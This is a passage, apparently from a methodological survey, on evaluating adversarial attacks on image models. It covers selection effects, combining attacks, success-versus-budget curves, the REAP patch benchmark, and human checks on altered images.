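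Yakura and Sakuma chose from 500 versions in this way, but their stricter rule required ten successes out of ten through both the loudspeaker and the radio. If 500 independent examples each had a true success rate of 60%, one would rarely score 20 out of 20. With a true rate of 80%, at least one almost certainly would. Their versions came from successive stages of one optimisation and differed in quality, so this calculation shows only how large the selection effect can be. An attacker can easily correct for it by playing the chosen example again and reporting the new results.

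Choosing the best result is legitimate when measuring how well a defence holds up. Carlini and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the model as fooled on a picture if any of them succeeds, because a real attacker would use whichever one worked. If two attacks each fool the model on 60% of pictures, together they may fool it on 60% to 100%. If the defence uses randomness, the tester should still repeat the successful attack with new random draws, because it may have succeeded by luck.

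An attack method also needs to be tested on more than one example. Shrestha and colleagues ran the optimisations for their main comparison from three random starting points, and counted a difference between two sets of ink colours as clear only if the ranges of their results did not overlap. They found a clear difference for three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image.

### The budget and the human check

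A success rate at a single budget is hard to compare with other results. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget until the attack always succeeds. The curve can also reveal faulty tests, because a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. With a max-norm budget of half the full range of pixel values, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of optimisation steps, because a rise in success would show that the attack had stopped too early.

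In the REAP benchmark, an adversarially trained version of DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch, but only 1.8% with a small patch and 3.6% with two large ones. The patches seemed to help the detector, and Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recognise the kind of patch used in its training. To check, they tried patches from other models and patches made for each sign. The strongest succeeded only 2.7% of the time in the simpler version of the benchmark. They tentatively accepted that the detector was robust to these attacks and called for further research.

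People should judge whether the original content is still recognisable from the views the model received, including the darkest and most oblique. Whether they notice the alteration matters only if the attack is supposed to be hidden. Song and colleagues used a language model to check that each edit looked plausible and kept the main subject. This makes it practical to screen thousands of pictures, but the language model can make mistakes, so people should check a random sample of the pictures it accepts.
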